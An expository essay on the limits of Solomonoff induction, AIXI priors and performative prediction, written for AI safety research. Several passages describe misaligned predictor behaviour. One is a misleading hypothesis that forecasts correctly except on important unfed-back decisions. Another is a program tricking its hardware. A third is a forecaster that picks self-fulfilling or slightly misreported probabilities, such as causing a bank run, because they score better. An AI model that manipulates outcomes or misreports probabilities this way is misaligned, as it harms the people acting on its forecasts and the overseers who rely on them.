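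The critic described the bounds as "asymptotic or average-case". The bounds limit total loss at every finite length, so they aren't asymptotic. But they limit only the total, which is enough for the objection.

A rival that starts with more weight than the truth can distort several forecasts before it loses its lead. Suppose it starts 10 bits ahead, at odds of 1,024 to 1, and assigns the true symbol a probability of 1/4 instead of 1 at five chosen steps. Each distortion divides those odds by four, so they fall to 256, 64, 16, 4 and finally 1 to 1. M favours the wrong symbol at all five steps and loses about 9 bits in total.

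The defender's bound does limit how long this can go on. A forecast that assigns at least 90 percent probability to the wrong symbol adds at least 3.32 bits of loss, so a bound of 1,000 bits allows at most 301 such forecasts, even on an infinite sequence. That guarantee is useful if each error costs a little money, but poor if a single error could be fatal. A further caveat in the exchange is that the bound assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas a program on a real computer might try to trick the hardware it runs on.

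### Actions that nobody takes

The critic's other example, false predictions about actions that people don't choose, need not use up any of the allowance. Suppose the manager of a waterworks can run either pump A or pump B each day. Pump A delivers 1 unit of water and pump B would deliver 2. The manager asks for a forecast for each pump and runs the one with the higher expected output, and the tape records only that pump's output.

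The true program predicts 1 unit from A and 2 from B. A rival program 10 bits shorter predicts 1 from A and 0 from B. With odds of 1,024 to 1 for the rival, the expected output of B is about 0.002 units, so the manager runs A. The tape records 1 unit, as both programs predicted, so the odds are the same the next morning. After 10,000 days, M's log loss is still zero, but the town has received 10,000 fewer units of water than B would have supplied.

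The convergence theorem holds in this example because every forecast about the recorded sequence was correct. Hutter's extension to other losses doesn't apply, since it assumes that the user's choice doesn't affect which outcomes the predictor receives. That is true when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella, because they find out whether it rained either way, but the manager never finds out what pump B would have done.

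If the rival made the opposite error, predicting 3 units from B when B would contaminate the supply, the manager would run B on the first day. The result would eliminate the rival at once, but the supply would already be contaminated. A false forecast about an action lasts until somebody tries it, so one that discourages the action can last forever.

Agents that learn from reward can make the first of these errors too, but Leike also discusses agents that seek only information. These agents do learn about actions they don't take, because they can concentrate on exploring without giving up reward. The waterworks manager could get some of the same benefit by running pump B one day in a hundred, since the first trial would refute the rival. This works as long as a trial does little harm.

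### Decisions that cannot be reversed

Some trials do permanent harm. Leike compares an agent's total reward with that of the best policy in hindsight and asks whether the average shortfall per step goes to zero. In general no agent can guarantee this, because some environments contain traps. Suppose an agent must go through one of two identical doors. Behind one it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it receives nothing. Whichever door the agent prefers is the wrong one in some environment, and there the shortfall grows by 1 at every step. An agent that chooses at random gets no more than half the available reward on average. But Leike proves that in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes, an agent whose behaviour approaches the optimum also has an average shortfall that goes to zero, given some minor conditions on how it discounts future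 rewards.

A person who acts on M's forecasts is in the same position as such an agent. If M wrongly predicts at step T that a reactor will remain stable, the accident eliminates the hypotheses that predicted stability, and M may predict perfectly from then on. Those later forecasts improve M's average accuracy without undoing the damage.

A reviewer on LessWrong argued that enough data, supplied before anyone asks for an output, must remove the influence of harmful hypotheses, although nobody can compute how much is enough. A commenter defending the argument that the universal prior is dangerous replied that a harmful hypothesis could predict correctly except on important decisions that never receive feedback. The commenter agreed, however, that the problem would not be important if people could get feedback on all important decisions and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

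The leap-year tape shows that which data the predictor sees can matter more than how much. A thousand copies of the record from 1901 to 2099 would leave the odds between the two rules unchanged. A tape that started in 1890 would show which rule was correct in 1900, which was not a leap year, and M would make its 10-bit error when nothing depended on the prediction.

The reviewer replied that feedback need not arrive while the system is in use, provided that people can tell which answer they want in every class of problem that a harmful hypothesis could recognise. They could then put those problems in the training data. The commenter answered that somebody must also find the relevant problems. People can search beforehand for inputs on which the system would fail, which researchers call adversarial training, or they can correct failures as they occur, if the failures are survivable. Only the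 search is available for an irreversible decision, and it works only if it finds a case where the misleading hypothesis already gives a wrong answer.

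## Limits of universal prediction: choice of machine, computability and self-inclusion

The convergence theorem and the error bounds apply to M for a given machine U. Using the predictor requires choosing U and then computing the forecasts on a computer in the same world as the data, and each of these steps weakens the guarantees.

### Choosing the machine

U can run programs written for another machine V if it first reads an interpreter for V. If the shortest interpreter takes c bits, every program for V becomes a program for U with c extra bits. So for every string x:

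K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x)

This is the invariance theorem, which also holds with U and V exchanged, although the interpreter for that direction may have a different length. On any sequence, the total log loss of U's predictor exceeds that of V's by at most c bits.

How reassuring this is depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and let a sequence grow, its complexity per symbol on one machine converges to that on the other. If we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Suppose we flip a coin a million times and build a machine that prints the resulting string if its first input bit is 1. If the first bit is 0, the machine runs the rest of its input as a program for U. This machine is universal because it can run every program for U with one extra bit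 of input. The string has a complexity of 1 bit on the new machine and almost certainly about a million bits on U.

The same trick changes forecasts. Suppose that on U, a program that prints 0s forever is 3 bits long, one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever is 13 bits long, and no other programs matter. After ten 0s, U's predictor gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next symbol is another 0. Now let V print ten 0s and then 1s forever if its first input bit is 1, and otherwise run U on the rest of its input. On V, the program for endless 0s has a weight of 1/16 and the other program has a weight of 1/2, so after ten 0s V's predictor gives a probability of about 89 percent that the next symbol is a 1.

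If the next bit is a 0 instead, it rules out the rival, and the two predictors agree from then on. V's predictor loses 3.17 bits at that step, but its total loss is at most 1 bit more than U's, because it gave the first ten 0s a higher probability. A designer could make the error far more confident by having V run U only when the input starts with twenty 0s. After ten 0s, V's predictor would then give another 0 a probability of only about one in four million, and its total loss would exceed U's by at most 20 bits. Even with such a small constant in the invariance theorem, the designer can choose when the error occurs.

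*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) calls machines of this kind "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. All the emeralds seen so far fit "green" and "grue" equally well, and which word is simpler depends on the language. Neth argues that the theory gives no reason to prefer a natural machine to a gruesome one.

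### Bad priors for agents

The choice of machine matters more for AIXI, the agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions, than for a sequence predictor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that for a deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on a predictor's errors only by a constant. It shows that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

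Their first construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first m actions. If each action is a 0 or a 1, the machine reads m extra bits before the program and flips each action whose corresponding bit is 1. The extra bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the simulated environment receives random actions whatever AIXI does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

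The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. It puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments until AIXI deviates from the policy, and then never gives reward again. The usual mixture itself gets ε times as much weight, where ε is small. Both give the same probabilities while AIXI follows the policy, so no observation changes this ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward for deviating is below ε, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

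Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and the dogmatic prior keeps it on a policy that guesses one bit in three correctly. Random guesses would be right half the time, but AIXI, like the waterworks manager, never tries the alternative and so never learns that it is better. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does predict well if it cares only about its next reward, since no later punishment then matters. The failure therefore requires planning. A predictor sees the actual symbol whatever it forecast, so the evidence can correct its prior. This supports the distinction that the 2011 commenters drew between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, but it is less reassuring for people who use the forecasts to choose actions.

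### Attempts to make the choice harmless

Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural machine by treating simulation as a random process, in which one machine imitates another with a probability that depends on the length of the interpreter. A stable long-run distribution would have singled out some machines as more natural, but Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists. They also consider requiring short interpreters between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but the same problem then arises in choosing the reference machine. The requirement may also exclude too few machines, since their dogmatic machine with ε at one thousandth can run ordinary programs with about 10 extra bits.

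Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information someone already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it, and a reader who has memorised the play needs only its title. Their background tape can likewise hold interpreters for every known programming language, so a short program can find whichever is convenient. The tape therefore answers the worry that a poor choice of U would make useful programs very long. But it doesn't exclude a machine like V, which could reserve most of its weight for one special program whatever the tape contains.

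Another reply is that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. By the invariance theorem, any two universal priors dominate each other up to a constant factor. If both are rescaled to proper probabilities, the merging theorem implies that their forecasts about the whole future converge with probability 1. Neth grants this but points out that it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after seeing finitely many green ones.

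### Individual random sequences

"With probability 1" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. When μ is deterministic, M converges without exception, because only one sequence can occur and M's total loss on it is finite. When μ is a fair coin, an endless run of heads is an exception, because the probability M assigns to heads approaches 1 while the true probability stays at 50 percent.

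Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that passes every test in a broad class of typicality tests that programs can carry out. An endless run of heads, for example, fails such a test for a fair coin. M is not guaranteed to converge on every random sequence. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik proved in 2007 that some universal priors fail to do so, and Tor Lattimore and Hutter later extended the result to every universal mixture. Sterkenburg showed that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

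This matters little to an operator, who has no chance of encountering an exception if the process is computable, and it doesn't change the bounds on expected error. Neth notes that convergence theorems for Bayesian predictors generally allow such exceptions. But the exceptions do rule out the claim that all universal priors eventually agree on every sequence.

### The diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The simplest proof uses the same kind of sequence as Leike's example against M, in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor gave the lower probability, or a 0 if the two probabilities are equal. The sequence built against M is incomputable, but if the predictor is computable, a program can calculate each forecast and print the symbol this rule selects, so the sequence it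 fails to learn is computable.

Laplace's rule of succession gives an example. It initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to a 1, so we write a 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so we write a 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. Continuing in this way produces the simple pattern 010101…, but Laplace's rule never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the symbol that comes next.

We could add this pattern to the predictor's hypotheses, but the enlarged predictor would also be computable, so another computable sequence would defeat it. M's forecasts converge to the correct ones on every computable sequence, so no program can compute them to whatever accuracy we choose.

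A program can still approach M(x) from below by running all programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. This total never falls, but a forecast is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), which can rise or fall as the estimates of both parts grow. In the earlier example with four programs, the weights after 01 were 9/64 for a 0 and 4/64 for a 1, so a 0 had a probability of 69 percent. Suppose that after a year of computing, a 3-bit program turns out to print 011. It adds 8/64 to the weight for a 1, and the probability of a 0 falls to 43 percent. A 4-bit program that later prints 010 would raise it to 52 percent.

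Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that no program can approach M's forecasts steadily from below. If one could, we could print 1s until the program's estimate of M's probability for another 1 passed 50 percent, print a 0, and then repeat. The estimate would always pass 50 percent eventually, because M converges on sequences that end in endless 1s. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give more than 50 percent to the wrong symbol infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem. A program can only produce estimates that eventually converge to M's forecasts, with no way to tell how close the latest one is.

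Sterkenburg then asks when the user should stop and report a forecast. If a program decides, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, the user has no usable method. If we give up computability altogether, an ordinary mixture of all computable distributions also converges, and its probabilities add up to one. M's main advantage over this mixture is that M's values can be approached from below, but its forecasts cannot.

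### Convergence or approximation

Neth argues that these limits undermine the usual defence of Solomonoff induction. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that different universal priors converge. They answer the objection that M is incomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge, so the second answer undermines the first.

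Every computable predictor whose probabilities add up to one assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, such as the one Putnam's method builds against it. Another computable predictor may assign that sequence a positive probability. Suppose p is Laplace's rule and p′ starts with half its weight on 0101… and half on Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule assigns the first ten symbols of 0101… a probability of 1/2,772, so after those symbols p′ assigns odds of 2,772 to 1 in favor of the pattern. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is then more than 99.9 percent under p′ and 50 percent under p. As the pattern continues, the probability that it will last forever approaches one under p′ but stays at zero under p.

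Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor, even one that may seem too crude, such as Laplace's rule, counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal machine and finite limits. Advice to approximate M therefore excludes no computable predictor until someone also specifies a machine and a method of approximation.

One could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. They would then converge with each other, but Neth observes that they would all exclude some of the same computable sequences in advance, and M was meant to avoid assumptions of this kind. A referee suggested instead that a person's real probabilities are those of M, and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth agrees this would work if someone could hold such probabilities, but doubts that any physical system could.

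Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite both critics, defend M as a baseline. They agree that nobody can run it, and suggest that real systems aim for a similar regret bound against rival predictors that need much less computing power than the systems themselves. This avoids the dilemma by no longer requiring universal convergence of the system people run, so its users need to know which rivals the bound covers.

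### Limits on length and time

The most direct computable version of M limits the length and running time of programs, as in the exchange about error bounds. There are about 2 billion strings of up to 30 bits, so with limits of 30 bits and a million steps per symbol, one forecast takes at most about 2 × 10^15 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would finish in a small fraction of a second. With a limit of 60 bits, it could need 27 days for each symbol, and with 100 bits, about 80 billion years.

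If a 25-bit program that is fast enough prints the true sequence, the predictor's total loss is still at most 25 bits. The convergence guarantee no longer applies if the true program is too long or too slow. The sequence that Putnam's method builds against this predictor may well have a program shorter than 30 bits on a convenient machine, since the program only has to describe the search and then choose the less likely symbol. But it has to run the whole search for every symbol, which takes far longer than the million steps allowed.

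Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, replaces the fixed time limit with a penalty for slowness. In one version, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print x contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t to the weight of x. This prior is computable because once we have run every program for T steps, those that have not yet printed x can add at most 1/T in total to the weight of x, so we can bound the error in our estimate.

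The predictor's total loss on a sequence is then at most ℓ + log₂ t, where t is the time the true program has taken so far. The table gives this limit for a program of 1,000 bits after a million symbols.

| Steps to print n symbols | Limit on total loss | Limit per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,020 bits | 0.0010 bits |
| n² | 1,040 bits | 0.0010 bits |
| 2^√n | 2,000 bits | 0.0020 bits |
| 2^n | 1,001,000 bits | 1.001 bits |

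For the first three running times, the limit per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows. But the limit on the total keeps rising, so it no longer implies that the predictor makes only finitely many large errors. For the last running time, the limit is uninformative, because a forecaster that always assigns 50 percent probability loses only one bit per symbol. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a general trade-off between learning from little data and using little computing time.

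### Neural networks trained on random programs

A neural network can learn to approximate M without running a search for every forecast. The designers run random bits as programs on a universal machine, stop each program after a time limit, and train the network to predict the outputs. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the network's expected loss is lowest when its forecasts match those of the time-limited universal prior. Ebtekar and colleagues credit this approach to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2024), which used no real data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Aditya Cowsik and colleagues, 2026) extended it by evolving the generator of programs together with the network. Shaw and colleagues (2026) trained a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description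 of itself and the data.

Low loss in such training guarantees good prediction only on average over random programs. Suppose the network's total loss exceeds that of the time-limited prior by 0.01 bits on average. The output of a particular 20-bit program makes up about one in a million samples, so the excess loss on that output could be about 10,000 bits without raising the average above 0.01. Dominance would limit the loss on that output to 20 bits. A particular 40-bit program appears only about once in a trillion samples, so its output may never appear in training.

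Ebtekar and colleagues make the related point that training on samples from a universal prior does not determine how a network behaves on unseen inputs, so the synthetic data alone cannot explain why these networks do well on new problems. The networks must already favour some patterns over others before training. Chris Mingard and colleagues investigated this preference in 2025 by choosing a network's parameters at random and recording which logical functions it computed. Simple functions were much more common, with frequencies that roughly followed 2^(−complexity) on a measure based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but objects to treating it as an approximation of M. Every predictor favours whatever is short in some system of description, and a match with one compression algorithm does not establish the guarantees that depend on including all programs.

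*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects M to statistical models with continuous parameters. For any computable model that meets certain smoothness conditions, the paper constructs a single program that picks the parameters at random, in ever finer detail, while it generates data. The probability this program gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian average over the parameters. By dominance, M's total loss therefore exceeds that of Bayesian learning with the model by at most a constant. In the paper's bound, the extra loss from learning the parameters grows with the learning coefficient, a measure of the model's effective size. A coefficient of 50 adds about 1,000 bits after a million samples. The result guarantees that M does nearly as well as the model, but it doesn't limit how much worse than M a trained network can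 be.

### A world that contains the predictor

Even with unlimited computing power, M cannot include every possible world among its hypotheses. If a sequence depends on M's own forecasts, for example because people act on them, the process that generates it may be incomputable. If it is, no program in the mixture describes the process exactly, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Predictors with a time limit have a similar problem. Suppose the tape records the electricity use of the computer that runs the search described above. To reproduce that computer's work exactly, a hypothesis might need 2 × 10^15 steps per symbol, but the search limits it to a million. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the search then takes longer too. A simple rule might still predict the electricity use well, since the exact details of the search may hardly affect it. But the theorem would guarantee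 good predictions only if a program within the limits described the true process.

The difficulty is greater when two predictors forecast each other, since each would have to simulate a machine that is simulating it. In game theory, a prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive weight to what the other players actually do. AIXI's prior covers computable environments, but AIXI is incomputable, so the prior may not include an environment that contains another AIXI.

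### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to include such worlds, using reflective oracles. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability above p?", where the program may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

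The random answers prevent the diagonal argument from producing a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite. A fixed yes would make it output 0, and a fixed no would make it output 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed. Similarly, a sequence constructed to always contradict the predictor becomes a series of fair coin flips, and a forecast of 50 percent is correct.

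A universal mixture of all programs that can consult the oracle can be computed with the oracle, so the predictor's hypotheses can include a world that contains the predictor. If some program with access to the oracle generates the world, the mixture dominates the true distribution and its forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The proof relies on the oracle, which no ordinary computer can supply.

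*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses this construction for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. In one example, two copies of an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that has learned how similar the two are can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, so it expects more reward from cooperating.

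The paper first assumes that each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, then uses reflective oracles to build a prior that does so and covers all computable universes. The agents' forecasts converge to the true probabilities even though the other agents are learning too. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the agents' behaviour approaches a state in which each acts almost optimally given its own beliefs. Their convergence result doesn't guarantee a separate kind of equilibrium, which depends on how similar the agents really are. The construction thus restores accurate prediction in a shared world, but for agents that plan for reward.

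A reflective oracle also leaves some forecasts undetermined. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle's answers would be consistent whether the program's probability of outputting 1 was 0, 1/2 or 1. Each of these forecasts would be accurate if the oracle gave it, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one it gives.

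## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The convergence theorem assumes that reactions to a forecast do not change the data. In *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*, the user roystgnr described a case where they do. A predictor has seen four numbers from the real world and announces a guess for the fifth. If people act on the guess, the fifth number depends on the guess as well as on the first four, and a rule that was accurate when nobody heard its guesses starts to fail. To be right, the predictor must announce a fixed point, which is a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

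In roystgnr's examples, the right answer depends on who hears it. The list of people likely to kill someone tomorrow is probably much longer if the police will receive it and send armed teams to break into the homes of the people on it. The probability of a third world war may be higher if every government that hears a high figure has a reason to arm or strike first.

Other forecasts make themselves false, sometimes usefully. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a car's collision alarm, which prevents the crashes it predicts. It also discusses a medical model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of pneumonia. The risk was low because doctors had treated these patients more aggressively, so a hospital that treated them less because of the forecast would make it wrong.

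A question can also have no fixed point. Suppose a fire will kill people unless the town evacuates, and the town evacuates if the forecast chance of deaths is at least 50 percent. A forecast of 50 percent or more brings the chance close to zero, and a lower one leaves it close to 100 percent, so every forecast is wrong. This can happen only if people's behaviour changes suddenly at some forecast. If the chance changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must match the chance it produces, because the chance is at least zero when the forecast is zero and at most 100 percent when the forecast is 100 percent.

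### Does accuracy amount to a goal?

Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, argued that these feedback loops give a very powerful predictor something like a goal. With enough data, the predictor will favour a model of the world that contains the predictor and the people asking it questions. In that model, the chance of a future event depends on the predictor's answer, so the predictor takes the effects of its answer into account. He concluded that it selects forecasts that come true because it made them. He called this surprising, since a predictor only applies the rules of probability and does not search over its possible outputs.

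Several commenters rejected the last step. One wrote that methods like Solomonoff induction appear to treat correct and incorrect predictions symmetrically, so they have no reason to favour a forecast because it would come true. A user in the 2011 thread had already made this objection, saying that Solomonoff induction is "not attempting to minimise its error rate".

The objection to M is correct. Muehlhauser's argument shows that if people react to a forecast, it must be a fixed point to be accurate, but the argument doesn't show how a predictor would find such a forecast. M is a fixed function of past data, so it can give a forecast that becomes wrong once someone publishes it. Another commenter drew the same distinction. When the right answer depends on the answer given, the designers have to add a rule for choosing among the possible answers. One rule is to pick the most accurate answer,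 but a safer system might instead report that the question is circular.

### A bank run

The choice of rule matters most when a question has several fixed points. Suppose a newspaper publishes a weekly forecast of the chance that one of the country's banks will suffer a run, in which depositors withdraw more money than the bank can pay out. If the forecast is below 50 percent, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5 percent. If it is 50 percent or more, they rush to withdraw and the chance is 99 percent. The only fixed points are then 5 percent and 99 percent.

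A forecast of 5 percent has an expected log loss of 0.29 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for a forecast of 99 percent. Either forecast would be accurate if announced, but the second has a lower expected loss because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A system that chooses the forecast with the lower expected loss therefore announces 99 percent and causes the run. Over 100 weeks, its forecasts lead to about 99 runs, compared with about 5 if a newspaper always printed 5 percent.

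The system can do this without any goal of harming banks. Checking its record would not reveal a problem, because events it forecasts at 99 percent happen 99 percent of the time.

### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

A system that searches for the best score may not even be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption that John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do affect the event.

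Suppose a festival's chance of selling out is 56 percent plus a fifth of the percentage a newspaper forecasts. The only fixed point is 70 percent, because 56 + 14 = 70. If the newspaper prints 75 percent, the chance rises to 71 percent. The forecast is now 4 points too high, but its expected log loss is 0.875 bits, slightly less than the 0.881 bits for the honest forecast of 70 percent.

Expected log loss has two parts. The first is the loss that even an honest forecaster would expect, which is largest when the chance is 50 percent and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. The second is the extra loss from misreporting, which is the relative entropy D from the proof of the convergence theorem. Near the honest forecast, this extra loss grows with the square of the error, while the gain from making the outcome more certain grows in proportion to the error. A small enough misreport in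 the right direction therefore always lowers the expected loss, unless the fixed point is exactly 50 percent or small changes in the forecast have no effect. In the bank example, the best-scoring report was honest only because depositors ignored small changes in the forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove this more generally. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with a single fixed point where another report scores better. If people's reactions vary smoothly with the report and we draw those reactions at random under mild conditions, then with probability 1 the best-scoring report is not a fixed point, setting aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero.

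They also describe a bank run in which depositors react gradually, with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table applies log loss to their formula.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.7% | 0.44 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.36 bits |

The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same loss, but a forecast of about 97 percent has a lower loss than either. A system that searches for the forecast with the lowest loss would therefore make a run very likely and overstate its probability.

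The size of the error depends on the forecast's influence, meaning how many points the chance can move when the forecast moves by one point. For two outcomes and log loss, the paper's bound on the error is about 22 points multiplied by this influence. In the festival example, the influence is 0.2, so the error is at most about 4.5 points. For more outcomes, the paper relies on simulations with the quadratic score, another proper scoring rule. The simulations used random linear reactions to a forecast over five outcomes. Over 948 completed runs, the distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7.

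A different scoring rule can partly solve the problem. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to honest as the designer likes. These rules penalise errors at some probabilities far more heavily than at others. To keep the error within one percentage point when the influence is 0.5, an exponential rule such as theirs must penalise errors near 67 percent about 4,000 times as heavily as errors near 50 percent. If there are several fixed points, such a rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that Chan's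 model covers only two outcomes and particular forms of influence.

### Predict-O-Matic

These calculations assume that the system chooses its reports to score well. In 2019, after Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a general prediction machine, a debate began over whether a machine trained only to predict would do this. An engineer in the story explains that the machine's answer isn't really separate from the observation it expects. If so, asking how probable an event is, given that the machine predicts it, would mean asking how probable the event is given that it happens.

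One respondent expected the machine to treat data about itself, including its own forecasts, like any other data, as present learning algorithms do. The respondent offered $100 for a clear account of how such a system could still go wrong. A critic answered that if the machine makes forecasts in the real world and its loss depends on what happens next, training will favour versions that find fixed points. The respondent had been assuming a fixed archive of situations and outcomes, which new forecasts can't change. Much of the disagreement disappeared once they noticed this difference.

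The answer therefore depends on how the predictor produces the forecast. It might condition exactly on past data, be retrained repeatedly on data that earlier forecasts have affected, search explicitly for the best report, or be trained in a way that rewards influence.

### Exact conditioning

Laplace's rule of succession illustrates the effect of conditioning in the weekly bank example. With no records, the rule puts the probability of a run at 50 percent. The newspaper prints this, depositors panic, and a run almost certainly follows. The next forecast is 67 percent, and later ones approach 99 percent. But if the records begin with one quiet week, the first published forecast is 33 percent. Depositors stay calm, and the forecasts probably fall towards 5 percent.

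One week of data can therefore determine whether the country has about 5 runs in 100 weeks or about 99. The predictor never compares these futures, and it can remain near 5 percent indefinitely even though a forecast of 99 percent would have a lower loss. This makes it safer than a system that searches for the forecast with the lowest loss, but nothing in the rule makes it avoid the harmful fixed point.

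The same is true of M. If all its published forecasts stay below 50 percent, the chance of a run is always 5 percent. A rival that always predicts 5 percent has a short program, and the regret bound compares M with every rival on the weeks that actually happened, so M's forecasts must move towards 5 percent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result about learners in general. If a learner and its rivals are all scored on the outcomes that followed the learner's own forecasts, the learner's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average prediction error does. If each rival is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused, average regret goes to zero only for learners whose forecasts approach the best-scoring one.

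Repeated conditioning can still move a predictor gradually towards a self-fulfilling forecast. A commenter on the 2019 debate imagined a predictor that announces A or B each round, at random according to its current probabilities. A happens 99 percent of the time after it announces A, and B always happens after it announces B. The predictor wrongly assumes that its announcements have no effect and estimates a single frequency for A. Since slightly fewer As occur than it announces, its estimate falls, and it eventually announces B almost every time.

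But the drift can be extremely slow. With Laplace's rule, the expected share of As falls roughly as n^(−0.01) after n rounds, so halving it takes about 2^100 times as many rounds. If A came true only 90 percent of the time after its announcement, halving the share would take about 1,000 times as many rounds.

People can speed up the process. Another commenter described someone who often does whatever the machine predicts, as long as they understand how to. The predictions make this person's behaviour more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the next predictions make the behaviour more regular still. The machine and the person together reach a fixed point, even though the learning rule doesn't search for one.

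### Retraining on affected data

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues coined the term performative prediction for problems in which a model's predictions change the data it has to predict. They distinguished two standards that are the same when forecasts have no effect. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its influence on the data is taken into account. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that result from its own predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for probability forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

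The simplest way to retrain is to publish a forecast, measure how often the event then happens, and publish that frequency as the next forecast. In the bank run with gradual reactions, a forecast that starts at 50 percent falls to 47.6 percent, then 44.6 percent, and reaches about 10 percent after twelve rounds. A forecast that starts at 70 percent rises to 71.8 percent, then 73.8 percent, and reaches 89 percent after twelve rounds. The fixed point at 60 percent is unstable because changing the forecast by one point near it changes the chance of a run by about 1.2 points, so small errors grow.

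Retraining therefore selects among fixed points by their stability, not their score. The stable point it reaches depends on the initial forecast. A developer who understood the reactions to the forecast could avoid the run by starting with a low one, while a developer who didn't might start with a high one and cause the run.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes their parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the recorded outcomes. The calculation treats those outcomes as given. In the festival example, when the forecast is 70 percent, the festival sells out 70 percent of the time, so gradient descent leaves the forecast unchanged on average. When the forecast is 75 percent, the festival sells out only 71 percent of the time, so gradient descent lowers the forecast, even though this increases the expected loss. Under suitable conditions,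 repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent both converge to a fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues think systems that learn this way are probably safer than ones that search for the best-scoring report, because their forecasts are honest and they don't choose a fixed point to serve another goal. An operator could also try to use them only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point. But the researchers warn that training with the right incentives doesn't guarantee that the learned network will have the same objective on new questions.

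### Search inside the predictor

A predictor that searches for a consistent story can reach a fixed point even if nobody rewards it for its influence. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up by the writer who had offered the prize, describes a predictor that drafts an account of the future and revises it until it is plausible. Suppose the predictor has learned that a certain forecasting machine is nearly always right. A draft in which the machine's forecast is wrong looks implausible, so the predictor changes the forecast to match the outcome. The people in the story act differently when they hear the new forecast, so the outcome has to change too. The revisions stop when the forecast and the outcome agree.

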